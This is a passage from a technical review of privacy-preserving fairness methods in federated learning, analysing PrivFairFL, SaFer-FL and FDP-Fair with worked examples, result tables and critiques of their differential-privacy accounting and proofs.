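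In Abay and colleagues' version, each client adds noise to its own counts. With 100,000 phones and ε = 1, the noise in each total would have a standard deviation of about 450. Pentyala and colleagues reduce this to 1.4 with PrivFairFL-Pre, in which a group of servers adds the noise once, to totals that none of them can read. (Their other method, PrivFairFL-Post, adjusts decision thresholds after training.)

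### How PrivFairFL-Pre calculates the weights

PrivFairFL-Pre needs at least two computing servers. In the version for phones, each client belongs to one group, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Each client counts its positive and negative records and encodes its group as 1 or 0. It splits these three numbers into secret shares and sends them to the servers.
2. The servers add up the records for each combination of group and outcome. They cannot see which group a client belongs to, so they multiply its counts by its group value. A client in group 1 with 12 positive records adds 12 × 1 = 12 to its own group's total and 12 − 12 = 0 to the other's.
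3. The servers generate Laplace noise with scale 1/ε for each of the four totals and add it, still in shares.
4. They calculate a weight for each group s and outcome y, W(s, y) = N / (4 · C(s, y)), where C(s, y) is the noisy count and N is the sum of all four. They publish only the weights.
5. During training, each client multiplies the loss on a record by the weight for its group and outcome.

A hospital or bank with records from both groups would send four counts instead. Each record enters only one count, so the total privacy loss from adding or removing a record is ε, not 4ε.

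To generate the noise, every server contributes random bits, and the servers combine them into a secret number u between −0.5 and 0.5. They then calculate

x = −(1/ε) · sgn(u) · ln(1 − 2|u|),

where sgn(u) is 1 or −1, depending on the sign of u. With ε = 1, u = 0.4 gives noise of 1.61 and u = −0.1 gives −0.22. The printed pseudocode sets the sign to 0 instead of −1 when u is negative. An implementation that followed it literally would add no noise half of the time. The formula in the text is correct, so this is probably a slip.

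### A worked example

Suppose a federation has 6,000 records, only 200 of which are positive records from group B. The table compares the PrivFairFL-Pre weights, before noise, with the weights from Abay and colleagues' formula.

| | Count | PrivFairFL-Pre weight | Count × weight | Abay and colleagues' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, positive | 200 | 7.5 | 1,500 | 1.83 |
| Group B, negative | 800 | 1.875 | 1,500 | 0.79 |
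| Group A, positive | 2,000 | 0.75 | 1,500 | 0.92 |
| Group A, negative | 3,000 | 0.5 | 1,500 | 1.06 |

Both sets of weights make the outcome independent of the group. Abay and colleagues' weights keep the groups at their original sizes and the overall positive rate at 37 per cent. PrivFairFL-Pre gives all four categories the same total weight, so each group counts as half of the data and half of each group counts as positive. This is a much stronger intervention, with a positive record from group B counting 15 times as much as a negative record from group A. Neither rule guarantees a particular fairness gap in the finished model, because reweighting does not constrain the model's predictions.

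Noise hardly affects the weights in this example. At ε = 1, the noise in a count is between −3 and 3 about 95 per cent of the time. A count of 200 would then fall between 197 and 203, and the weight would stay between about 7.4 and 7.6. If the category had only 10 records, the noisy count would usually be between 7 and 13, so the published weight could be anywhere from 112 to 208, when the correct weight is 145.

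For even smaller counts, the weight can become negative because the protocol sets no lower limit on the noisy count. When a category has a single record, this happens about 18 per cent of the time, and the model then learns to get that record wrong. Setting a minimum for the noisy count would prevent this without weakening the privacy guarantee, since it would only change values that already contain noise.

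Clipping in DP-SGD can undo part of the weighting. Suppose the clipping length is 1 and every record has a gradient of length 0.5 before weighting. The weights change this length to 3.75 for a positive record from group B and 0.25 for a negative record from group A. Clipping then shortens the longer gradient to 1, so the ratio of the two lengths falls from 15 to 4. Clipping before weighting would preserve the ratio, but one record could then contribute a gradient of length 7.5, when the noise is meant to hide a length of at most 1.

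### A weakness in noise that servers scale after drawing it

The proof that Laplace noise gives differential privacy assumes exact real numbers, but secure computation usually works with a fixed number of digits. Fu and Wang (2026) found in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* that this limited precision can destroy the guarantee when a protocol draws standard noise and then multiplies it by a public number.

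Suppose a system stores numbers to two decimal places and needs noise ten times as large as the standard amount. It draws 0.37 and multiplies it by 10 to get 3.70. Noise generated this way always has a zero in the second decimal place, so the published total has the same second decimal as the exact total. An attacker comparing two possible datasets can often use that digit to rule one out. Fu and Wang simulated this attack on two other systems, following the noise procedures described in those systems' papers, and identified the correct dataset almost every time when the multiplier was 2 or more.

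Fu and Wang do not list PrivFairFL among the vulnerable systems, but it generates noise in the same way, multiplying by 1/ε. At ε = 1, the setting in its main experiments, the multiplier is 1 and the problem does not arise. At ε = 0.1, the noisy counts would reveal the remainder of each exact count after division by 5, which is enough to detect one added record. At ε = 0.5 or 0.25, they would reveal nothing extra, because counts are whole numbers and the servers calculate in binary. PrivFairFL-Pre publishes weights rather than the noisy counts, and rounding in the division may hide the pattern. Nobody seems to have tested whether the attack works on the weights. Fu and Wang propose drawing whole-number noise directly at the required size, which removes the weakness and is much faster.

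### Running times

PrivFairFL-Pre's running time depends on the number of servers and how a corrupt server might behave. The table shows times for 109 clients. In every arrangement, the clients' data stay secret if no more than one server is corrupt.

| Servers | Behaviour of a corrupt server | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees | 0.10 s |
| 3 | Follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it sees | 0.02 s |
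| 2 | May deviate from the protocol | 3.55 s |
| 3 | May deviate from the protocol | 0.06 s |
| 4 | May deviate from the protocol | 0.02 s |

The time grows in proportion to the number of clients. In a simulation that used copies of the same clients, three servers of the less dangerous kind took about 0.8 seconds for hundreds of thousands of clients.

The servers in these tests were all in the same place and had a very fast connection. Servers run by independent organizations would probably be further apart, which would slow secure computation because it requires many exchanges between them. Fu and Wang needed about 19 seconds to draw a single Laplace value with two servers and a network delay of up to 100 milliseconds. PrivFairFL-Pre needs four such values, but only once before training, so even a minute or two would be acceptable.

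### Results on advertisements and films

Pentyala and colleagues tested the method on two recommendation tasks, with gender as the sensitive attribute. In the ADS dataset, 120 users each rated 300 advertisements, and the experiments use the 109 users who gave at least one positive rating. The other dataset is a sample of 75 users from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. In both tasks, the model predicts whether a user will rate an item above 3 out of 5. The table gives averages over three runs. "Average gap" is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

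| | ADS: accuracy | ADS: true positive rate gap | ADS: average gap | MovieLens: accuracy | MovieLens: true positive rate gap | MovieLens: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on pooled data | 85.8% | 0.070 | 0.037 | 62.2% | 0.091 | 0.141 |
| Federated averaging | 85.0% | 0.089 | 0.050 | 59.0% | 0.081 | 0.096 |
| With DP-SGD | 85.2% | 0.070 | 0.043 | 58.3% | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| With DP-SGD and reweighting, noise added by each client | 83.5% | 0.036 | 0.033 | 58.5% | 0.042 | 0.052 |
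| PrivFairFL-Pre with DP-SGD | 83.6% | 0.018 | 0.027 | 58.5% | 0.042 | 0.051 |

On ADS, PrivFairFL-Pre cut the true positive rate gap from 0.070 to 0.018 and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. But all of these models miss most of the advertisements that users like. The gap and the reported ratio between the two groups' true positive rates imply rates of roughly 5 and 14 per cent for federated averaging, and 15 and 17 per cent for PrivFairFL-Pre. Weights that balance positive and negative ratings would normally raise these rates much further, and clipping may be one reason they did not.

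The MovieLens results do not support the method. DP-SGD alone had smaller fairness gaps than DP-SGD with reweighting. About 58.1 per cent of the ratings in the sample are positive, so a model that always predicted a positive rating would be nearly as accurate as PrivFairFL-Pre and would have no fairness gap.

On MovieLens, the results were almost the same whether the servers or the clients generated the noise. With 75 clients, the clients' combined noise has a standard deviation of only about 12. Server-generated noise would have a larger advantage with many more clients or a smaller ε. Pentyala and colleagues report almost no change in accuracy or fairness when they varied ε from 0.25 to 50 with server-generated noise.

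The results table is labelled ε = 1, but this can only be the budget for the counts. On MovieLens, each client trained for 300 rounds and took two steps per round, each using all of its data and noise 1.1 times the clipping length. After these 600 steps, the standard bound for a single record is above ε = 300 at δ = 10⁻⁵ against anyone who sees that client's updates. If the servers combined the updates by secure computation, the noise from all 75 clients would add up and ε would be lower, but the model's privacy guarantee would still have to include the privacy loss from training.

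### One record or one person

Pentyala and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing in one training example of one client. When the client is a phone, however, all its records share the owner's value of the sensitive attribute. If the owner's group changes, all those records move from one group's counts to the other's.

In the ADS experiment, each user contributes 240 ratings to the training data. Removing a user changes the counts by 240 in total, so the guarantee for a whole person is ε = 240. Changing a user's gender takes 240 ratings out of one group's counts and adds them to the other's, which gives ε = 480. If a user has 40 positive and 200 negative ratings, the number of positive ratings by women is 40 higher when that user is a woman, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 cannot hide that difference. Someone who knew the other users' data could infer the user's gender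 from the published weights.

The method thus gives its weakest protection to the sensitive attribute, the information it is mainly meant to protect. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, similarly notes in draft guidelines that hiding single taxi trips does not hide where someone lives. On MovieLens, where the number of ratings varies by user, the most active users would have the least protection.

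The usual remedy is to limit how many records each person contributes. If each client counted at most 10 ratings, changing someone's group would change the counts by at most 20, and noise with scale 20 would hide that change at ε = 1. With 109 users, the noise would have a standard deviation of 28 in a total of about 1,090 ratings, which is too much for a small category. With 100,000 users, it would hardly matter. The servers could use the same protocol, and only the clients' counts and the size of the noise would change.

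The problem is smaller in a federation of hospitals if each patient has only one record, because changing a patient's group then moves one record, with a privacy loss of 2ε.

### SaFer-FL: the same idea with one server

Independent servers can be difficult to arrange. In *Privacy-preserving and fairness-aware secure aggregation in federated learning*, El Bacha, Akram and colleagues (2026) propose SaFer-FL, which needs only the ordinary federated server. Before training, a trusted dealer gives each client a secret key and gives the server a key that decrypts only the sum of the clients' messages.

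Each client then encrypts its four counts by group and outcome, along with two indicators of which group the client belongs to. The server decrypts the totals, calculates four weights and sends them to the clients. In each round, clients train with these weights, add a little noise to their model parameters and encrypt the result. The server obtains only the noisy sum.

Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so SaFer-FL uses a whole-number version of Laplace noise. The probability of drawing k is

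Pr(X = k) = (1 − p) / (1 + p) · p^|k|, with p = e^(−ε/Δ),

where Δ is the largest change that one unit of data can cause. For ε = 1 and Δ = 1, the noise is 0 with probability 0.46, and 1 or −1 with probability 0.17 each.

The clients generate this noise jointly. Each of n clients draws two numbers from a negative binomial distribution with parameter 1/n and contributes the difference between them. The sum of these differences has exactly the distribution above. With 75 clients, almost 99 per cent of the differences are zero, so the guarantee depends on secure aggregation hiding each client's message.

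This approach adds little overhead because clients can draw their contributions without communicating. In *SoK*, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) surveyed 22 systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy and found that it was the most common way to generate noise. But clients know their own contributions, so if 15 of 75 clients collude, they can subtract theirs, leaving only 80 per cent of the intended noise variance. The same loss occurs if 15 clients leave out their noise.

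### SaFer-FL's results

El Bacha and colleagues used a MovieLens sample of 75 users and divided the COMPAS reoffending dataset among 20 artificial clients. The sensitive attribute was again gender.

| | MovieLens: accuracy | MovieLens: true positive rate gap | MovieLens: average gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: true positive rate gap | COMPAS: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 62.4% | 0.091 | 0.141 | 70.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
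| PrivFairFL-Pre | 58.5% | 0.042 | 0.051 | – | – | – |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 62.0% | 0.0003 | 0.014 | 70.4% | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 10 | 61.2% | 0.020 | 0.032 | 69.4% | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 5 | 59.8% | 0.036 | 0.038 | 68.8% | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| SaFer-FL, ε = 1 | 58.8% | 0.001 | 0.042 | 68.0% | 0.070 | 0.043 |

Without noise, SaFer-FL substantially reduced both gaps on both datasets and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With noise, accuracy fell steadily as ε decreased, but the gaps followed no clear pattern. At ε = 1 on MovieLens, the true positive rate gap was almost zero, but the average gap of 0.042 implies a false positive rate gap of about 0.083. Accuracy was again close to the share of positive ratings, about 58 per cent.

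The difference between PrivFairFL-Pre and SaFer-FL without noise largely measures the effect of noise, because the PrivFairFL-Pre results are the 2022 figures, which come from training with heavy DP-SGD noise. The federated averaging baseline is also doubtful, because its two MovieLens gaps, 0.091 and 0.141, are identical to those that Pentyala and colleagues reported for training on pooled data. Their federated model had gaps of 0.081 and 0.096, and using those would make SaFer-FL's improvement somewhat smaller.

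### The new normalization cancels out

El Bacha and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to a new formula for the weights. They argue that N in PrivFairFL-Pre's formula, the total number of records, lets the larger group dominate. They replace it with

N_new = α · N_B + β · N_A,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of records in the larger and smaller group, and α and β are the shares of clients that belong to groups A and B.

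Suppose 60 per cent of the clients in the earlier example belong to group A. N_new is then 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,600, and the weights become 3.25, 0.8125, 0.325 and 0.217. Each is 43 per cent of its earlier value, so the balance between the groups has not changed. A positive record from group B still counts 15 times as much as a negative one from group A.

SaFer-FL's training loss then removes even the common factor. For each batch, clients calculate

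L = Σᵢ W(sᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓᵢ / Σᵢ W(sᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on record i. Multiplying all the weights by 0.43 changes the numerator and the denominator equally, and L stays the same. With this loss, the old and new formulas produce exactly the same model, so the new formula cannot explain the improvement.

On phones, dividing by the sum of the weights also cancels the weighting between groups. If all the records on a phone come from group B, only the ratio of that group's two weights matters, which is 7.5 to 1.875, or 4 to 1. The weights still balance positive and negative records within each group, which may be why the gaps on MovieLens narrowed, but they do not give the groups equal influence. About 32 per cent of the users in the sample are women, so if every client's model counts equally, women's models make up about 32 per cent of the average. On COMPAS, where a client can hold records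 from both groups, some of the weighting between groups remains.

### What SaFer-FL's privacy budget covers

El Bacha and colleagues state that the noise gives the whole procedure an ε-differential privacy guarantee, but in the published algorithm clients add noise only to their models. The server learns the exact number of clients in each group and the exact count for each combination of group and outcome, and all clients receive weights calculated from those counts. Noise in the later training rounds does not protect the counts. If the federation repeated the calculation after one person joined, the change in the counts would reveal that person's group and number of positive ratings.

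Clients could fix this by adding whole-number noise to the six values before encrypting them, as they do with the model parameters. The noise would have to be large enough to hide all of a person's records, for the same reason as in PrivFairFL-Pre.

It is also unclear whether the stated ε covers one training round or all 300, because the paper does not explain how it divided the privacy budget. Every client takes part in every round, and the algorithm draws new noise each time with the same ε. If ε = 1 applies to each round, the rounds add up to ε = 300, and a tighter calculation still gives about 230 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If ε = 1 covers the whole training run and is split equally, each round gets ε = 1/300 and needs noise 300 times as large.

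Either interpretation also requires a value for Δ, the largest effect that one record or one client can have on the model parameters. DP-SGD limits this effect by clipping gradients, but SaFer-FL's algorithm has no clipping step. Capano and colleagues note that gradients can be arbitrarily large without one. For logistic regression, the model used in these experiments, one could calculate a limit from the range of the features, the learning rate and the number of steps. Without that limit and a stated unit of privacy, the reported values of ε have no definite meaning.

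### Whom each design trusts

PrivFairFL-Pre moves trust from one server to several. In the two-server versions, the clients' data stay secret as long as the servers do not collude. In the three-server versions, any two servers can reconstruct everything, so at least two must be honest. Three virtual machines rented by the same company would meet the protocol's technical requirements but offer little protection against that company. Clients can go offline after sending their shares. They cannot weaken the noise, because they do not generate it, but they can still distort the weights by reporting false counts.

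SaFer-FL does not need several servers, but it relies on the dealer, who creates every client's secret key. If the dealer gives those keys to the server, the server can decrypt each client's counts and updates. El Bacha and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol and that every client is honest. The second assumption is harder to justify for thousands of phones than for a few hospitals with contracts between them.

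The SaFer-FL paper criticizes secure multiparty computation as a bottleneck in large federations but gives no running times for SaFer-FL. According to its analysis, the server's work grows with the square of the number of clients, and the setup requires a secret channel between every pair of clients, which is about five billion channels for 100,000 phones. PrivFairFL-Pre's work grows only in proportion to the number of clients, so it is better suited to phones, at least for the counts. SaFer-FL is more practical for a small group of institutions that already trust one another to follow the protocol and can agree on someone to issue the keys.

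## Setting group-specific decision thresholds under privacy

Threshold methods, unlike reweighting, start from a trained model and choose a separate cut-off score for each group, so they can target a fairness criterion directly. They work with any model that outputs a score and need no retraining. Researchers call them post-processing methods, but the term is unrelated to the post-processing property of differential privacy.

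### One model, two thresholds

A classifier typically gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and accepts everyone above 0.50. In the example of 1,000 applicants, it accepts 80 per cent of the qualified people in group A and 70 per cent of those in group B. Suppose another 10 of the 100 qualified people in group B score between 0.42 and 0.50. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.42 raises its true positive rate to 80 per cent, the same as group A's, so the model satisfies equal opportunity. To satisfy demographic parity, one would instead move the threshold until both groups had the same overall acceptance rate.

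Equalized odds is harder to reach than equal opportunity because the groups' false positive rates must match too. If 24 of the 300 unqualified people in group B also score between 0.42 and 0.50, the lower threshold raises that group's false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.28, while group A's stays at 0.20. A group's ROC curve shows the true and false positive rates at every possible threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that one fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity if the curves are continuous. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point on their curves, which might meet only where the model accepts everyone or no one. The remedy is to use two thresholds within a group and decide at random for people who score between them.

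Enforcing equalized odds can make one group worse off without helping the other. In the example, if only the accept or reject decisions are available, the most accurate rule that satisfies equalized odds doesn't change group B's decisions. In group A, it keeps a random 87 per cent of the acceptances and turns a random 3 per cent of the rejections into acceptances. Group A's true positive rate falls to 0.70, its false positive rate stays at 0.20, and total errors rise from 210 to 240. The group that the model predicts worst limits how well any rule that satisfies equalized odds can perform. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to improve the model for that group.

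### The attribute at prediction

Group-specific thresholds require the sensitive attribute of every new applicant. A credit card company that is not allowed to ask about race therefore cannot use them for racial groups. Applicants also have a reason to claim they belong to the group with the lower threshold.

A phone can store both groups' thresholds and apply the right one itself, so its owner's group need not leave the device. The decision may still reveal the group. If the threshold is 0.50 for group A and 0.42 for group B, anyone who learns that a person with a score of 0.45 was accepted knows that this person belongs to group B.

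If the sensitive attribute is unavailable, the model can estimate group membership from the other features. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) shows how errors in that estimate reduce accuracy. In its test problems, the most accurate classifier is already fair, but the inaccurate group estimates make it look unfair, so adjusting it for fairness adds errors without making it fairer.

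### PrivFairFL-Post

Choosing the thresholds requires statistics on scores, outcomes and groups from the whole federation, and not every federated method protects these statistics. *FedFACT* (2025), for example, adjusts a model's outputs by exchanging only a set of fairness multipliers, and leaves differential privacy or encryption optional.

PrivFairFL-Post, the second method of Pentyala and colleagues, has three steps:

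1. Each client applies the finished model to its training records. It sends the computing servers secret shares of each record's score, true outcome and sensitive attribute.
2. The servers compare every score with 1,001 thresholds (0.000, 0.001 and so on up to 1.000). At each threshold they count true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each group, and add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to all eight counts. From these they calculate a noisy ROC curve for each group.
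3. One server receives the curves, chooses a threshold for each group and sends the thresholds to the clients.

The method suits phones as well as hospitals, because no client needs records from both groups. However, it reuses the training records to set thresholds, which is a weakness because a model that has partly memorized those records scores them unusually well. Thresholds that are fair for them may therefore not be fair for new people.

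Calculating the thresholds is slow because the servers must compare values they cannot read. The ADS advertising data, with about 26,000 training records, requires some 26 million comparisons. The calculation took 2.2 hours with three servers that follow the protocol and 12 hours with two. With two servers, one of which might deviate from the protocol, it took almost 14 days. PrivFairFL-Pre needed less than four seconds in every arrangement. Pentyala and colleagues consider the longer times acceptable because the calculation happens only once, after training.

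At ε = 1, PrivFairFL-Post had the smallest fairness gaps of all the methods tested. Its true positive rate gap was 0.008 on ADS, with an accuracy of 85.2 per cent, and 0.006 on MovieLens, with an accuracy of 58.5 per cent. But the reported ratios between the groups' true positive rates suggest that the models made nearly the same prediction for everyone. On ADS, the gap and the ratio together imply true positive rates of only about 1 and 2 per cent, so the model rejected nearly every advertisement that users liked. On MovieLens they imply rates close to 100 per cent, and the accuracy is about what a model would get by always predicting a positive rating. These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over three runs. The results are weak evidence of how well the thresholds work, since a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has no fairness gap.

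### What the stated ε covers

The noise is necessary because an exact ROC curve can reveal the data behind it. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) describes two attacks from earlier work. One reconstructs the underlying data from the curve and a subset of the true data. The other finds an unknown outcome by trying each possible value and checking which one fits the curve.

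Pentyala and colleagues argue that noise with scale 1/ε is enough because each count changes by at most 1 and the eight counts concern disjoint sets of records. This is true at any single threshold, but each record affects the counts at every threshold. For example, a qualified member of group B with a score of 0.60 is a true positive at every threshold up to 0.60 and a false negative at every threshold above that. Adding this person's record changes one count at each of the 1,001 thresholds, and each of those counts has its own noise.

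By simple composition, the guarantee for the whole curve is therefore 1,001ε, or 1,001 at the stated ε = 1. A tighter calculation still gives several hundred at δ = 10⁻⁵. An attacker who knew everyone else's data could remove most of the noise by averaging across thresholds. The noise in one count has a standard deviation of 1.4, but the average over the 601 thresholds from 0 to 0.60 has a standard deviation of only 0.06, far too little to hide a difference of 1. The servers publish rates rather than counts, which makes the attacker's calculation less direct but does not restore the guarantee. As with PrivFairFL-Pre, the bound for a whole person is even weaker.

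*Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) adjusts a classifier for demographic parity on a single server. It avoids this kind of error by stating a total privacy budget of ε + ε₀ + ε₁, the sum of the budgets for its separate parts.

### Three ways to release the counts

To keep the total at ε = 1, PrivFairFL-Post would have to give each threshold a budget of 1/1,001. The noise in each count would then have a standard deviation of about 1,416, while the ADS training records, divided among eight counts, average only about 3,300 per count.

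A histogram provides the same information with much less noise. It counts how many people in a category, such as the qualified members of group B, have scores in each narrow interval. Each record falls into only one interval, so every count can use the full privacy budget, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 1.4. The number of people above a threshold is the sum of the counts for the intervals above it. With 1,001 intervals, the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of at most about 45.

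A binary tree stores counts at several levels of detail: the total, the two halves of the score range, the four quarters, and so on. The number of people with scores above 0.25 is the count for the upper half plus the count for the second quarter, so it requires adding two noisy numbers instead of hundreds. However, each record appears once at every level, so the levels must share the privacy budget. A tree with 11 levels has 1,024 intervals at the lowest level. Each level gets a budget of 1/11, so each count has noise with a standard deviation of 15.6. A sum uses at most ten counts, so the standard deviation of its noise is at most about 49.

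At this resolution, the tree is slightly worse than the histogram. The tree does better on finer grids, because doubling the number of intervals multiplies the histogram's worst-case noise by 1.4 but adds only one level to the tree. The table uses Laplace noise and a total of ε = 1 to hide the presence of one record. Its figures are standard deviations, and those for the histogram and the tree are worst-case values.

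| Intervals | Separate count at each threshold | Histogram | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 362 | 23 | 36 |
| 1,024 | 1,448 | 45 | 49 |
| 4,096 | 5,793 | 91 | 64 |
| 65,536 | 92,682 | 362 | 96 |

The size of the smallest category determines whether noise of 45 matters. The noise makes the true positive rate meaningless for a category of 100 qualified people, but changes it by less than half a percentage point for one of 10,000.

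*Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025) uses trees of counts for federated evaluation. Each client sorts its scores into intervals, adds a little noise to the counts and sends them through secure aggregation. In the main setting, the tree's lowest level has 4,096 intervals, and a client sends about 8,000 numbers for each of the two outcomes. The area between the true and estimated ROC curves was often about 0.001, and it remained small at ε = 1 and below. One set of noisy counts is enough to estimate the entire curve, but T evaluations on the same data use a total privacy budget of Tε.

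Xu and Cormode do not calculate separate curves for sensitive groups. PrivFairFL-Post could use their method to do so if clients submitted one tree for each combination of group and outcome, with zeros for any combination missing from their data. Each record would enter only one of the four trees, so the total privacy loss from adding or removing it would still be ε. Because clients can read their own scores, the servers would no longer need to make millions of secret comparisons.

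### The fair Bayes rule

Xue and Yu also use a tree in FDP-Fair, a method for demographic parity under federated differential privacy, which protects each individual record in everything a client sends. They start from a formula for the most accurate classifier whose parity gap is at most α.

Let η(x) be the probability that a person with features x is qualified, which may differ between groups, and let π_A and π_B be the groups' shares of the population. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with η(x) of at least 1/2. The fair rule moves the two thresholds in opposite directions:

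threshold for A = 1/2 + τ / (2π_A), threshold for B = 1/2 − τ / (2π_B).

A single number τ therefore determines both thresholds, and the best τ is the value closest to zero that brings the gap within α. If group A is 60 per cent of the population and τ = 0.12, the thresholds are 0.60 for A and 0.35 for B.

The smaller group's threshold moves further because each decision there changes the gap more. Accepting someone from group B with a 35 per cent chance of being qualified adds 0.30 expected errors and, with 400 members, raises the group's acceptance rate by 1/400. Rejecting someone from group A with a 60 per cent chance adds 0.20 expected errors and lowers that group's rate by 1/600. Both changes add 120 expected errors per unit of gap closed (0.30 × 400 and 0.20 × 600), so moving one threshold further and the other less would not achieve the same reduction with fewer errors.

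FDP-Fair needs the sensitive attribute at prediction to choose both the formula for η and the threshold. Xue and Yu write that minor changes would adapt the method to equal opportunity.

### How FDP-Fair finds τ

Each client first divides its records into a training half and a calibration half. The method then has five steps:

1. From the training half, each client estimates the groups' shares and, for each group, how common every combination of features is among all its members and among the qualified ones. It adds noise to each share, and a smooth random function to each of the other estimates. The server can then evaluate these estimates anywhere without further privacy loss.
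2. The server combines the estimates into η and the group shares, and returns them to the clients.
3. For each calibration record, the client calculates the value of τ at which that person's decision would change. A member of group B with η = 0.45 has the value 0.04, because the threshold for B falls to 0.45 when τ = 0.04. The client counts these values in a binary tree for each group, adds Gaussian noise to every count and sends the trees to the server.
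4. The server estimates the parity gap for every τ on the grid and corrects the resulting curve.
5. It chooses the τ closest to zero whose estimated gap is near α, or τ = 0 if the gap there is already small enough.

Step 4 corrects the noisy estimates because they can rise as τ increases, whereas the true gap (A's rate minus B's) never does. The server looks for a curve that never rises and stays within a tolerance ω of the estimates. Suppose the estimates are 0.30, 0.22, 0.25 and 0.10. With ω = 0.02, the corrected values are 0.32, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.12. No such curve exists if ω is 0.01, so the algorithm stops without a result.

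For their experiments, Xue and Yu used a variant that always returns a curve, though the curve may rise in places. As printed, the variant smooths only positive gaps because it replaces negative lower limits with zero.

### Testing the privacy proof

Replacing one person's record changes at most two counts at each level of a tree. The noise is set to account for this and for the number of levels, so it is enough to protect privacy. Choosing τ uses only the noisy trees and the earlier private estimates, so it causes no further privacy loss.

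The first step is less secure. Each client releases six noisy estimates, three for each group, with a budget of ε/4 each. The proof counts the four feature estimates as two because groups A and B consist of different people. But Xue and Yu define neighbouring datasets by replacement, which can move a person from one group to the other and change all six estimates. Simple composition then gives a total of 1.5ε. The guarantee is therefore weaker for the sensitive attribute than for features that leave the group unchanged. Giving each estimate a budget of ε/6 would fix this.

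The scale of the random functions also depends on the client's exact group sizes, which are private. In theory, such a function has infinitely many independent components, which are enough to determine its scale exactly, and therefore the group's size. The experiments use 35 components, which reveal almost nothing about whether a group has one person more or fewer. Setting the scale from a public lower limit on group size would remove the problem.

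For a single server, Xue and Yu propose a simpler method called CDP-Fair, but its proof has a more serious flaw. CDP-Fair calculates the exact gap for every τ, shifts the whole curve up or down by one random amount, and takes the τ at which the shifted curve first reaches the permitted gap. The exact curve is flat except for a step wherever someone's decision changes, so the published τ is either zero or exactly equal to one person's value.

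In their simulation with 5,000 records and ε = 1, a member of the smaller group whose value lies near the correct τ would determine the result about 3.5 per cent of the time. Without that person in the data, the same result would have probability zero, so differential privacy would allow it a probability of at most δ, about 0.00000016 here. The proof does not cover this case because it compares only the probabilities that τ is at or below a given value, while the definition applies to every set of outputs, including a single number. FDP-Fair avoids the problem by choosing from a fixed grid and adding separate noise to each count.

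### Four costs

The theorems on fairness and accuracy assume that all clients' records come from the same population, which would not hold for hospitals with different patients. They also assume that neither group is negligibly small, that the features cover their whole range, and that η varies smoothly with the features. Only a few people can lie very close to the thresholds, but the gap must still change clearly when τ moves. The uncorrected gap must not be just below α.

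Under these assumptions, the parity gap of FDP-Fair exceeds α by at most a small amount with high probability, and this amount shrinks as the data grow. For CDP-Fair with N records, the excess is of order 1/√N + 1/(Nε), ignoring logarithmic factors. An operator who needs a true gap below α can set a slightly lower target. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) gives a similar result for a single-server method that handles more than two outcomes. The method's expected gap approaches the target at the rate log(N)/√N.

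Xue and Yu assess FDP-Fair's accuracy by measuring how far it falls short of the best fair classifier. They take each decision where the two classifiers differ and weight it by its distance from the fair threshold, so the measure is never negative. A simple difference in error rates could be negative, because an unfair classifier may make fewer errors than the best fair one.

With S clients holding N records each, the upper limit is a sum of four terms. In the table, n = SN, m = SN²ε² and d is the number of features. The exponent β measures smoothness, and a larger γ means fewer people are near the thresholds. The numerical columns assume five clients with 2,000 records each, ε = 0.1 and β = γ = 1.

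| Cost | Term | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to classify | n^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) | 0.010 | 0.215 |
| Privacy in classification | m^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+2d)) | 0.017 | 0.330 |
| Finding τ without privacy | n^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Privacy in finding τ | m^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |

The last two error terms disappear if the most accurate classifier is already fair enough. The values omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the error terms scale rather than how many errors to expect. More features make η much harder to estimate but do not affect the error from finding τ. Spreading the same records over more clients lowers m and raises both privacy error terms, because each client adds its own noise.

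The omitted factors can be large. In one of Xue and Yu's simulations, five clients have 2,000 records each, and their tree-size rule gives 14 levels. At ε = 1, the noise in a client's count above a given τ has a standard deviation of up to 106, while the smaller group has only about 300 calibration records per client. Averaging over the five clients still leaves an error of up to about 0.16 in that group's acceptance rate. This probably explains why the estimated curve fluctuated so much that Xue and Yu needed the variant correction. A six-level tree would reduce the standard deviation to about 45, but the smaller group's threshold could then change only in steps of about 0.05.

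The corollary for equal clients also gives the wrong smoothing width for the estimates of η. The exponents in the printed formula contain an extra factor of 1 + γ, which is not in the theorem for one server. Using the printed formula would smooth the estimates too little, so noise would dominate them.

### Experiments with FDP-Fair

Xue and Yu tested FDP-Fair in simulations with four to six clients and ε from 0.75 to 10, repeating each test 200 times. The most accurate classifier without a fairness constraint had an error rate of 0.106 and a parity gap of 0.559. They report that FDP-Fair broadly kept the gap within the chosen limit, and that errors fell with a larger ε, a looser limit or more clients of the same size. When they divided a fixed total of 7,200 records among one to five clients, errors increased with the number of clients.

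They also tested it on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on 40,000 law school applications, comparing white and non-white applicants. FDP-Fair and CDP-Fair had similar error rates on Adult and kept the gap below the limit on both datasets. Both methods ran on a single server in these tests, so only the simulations test the federated part of FDP-Fair.

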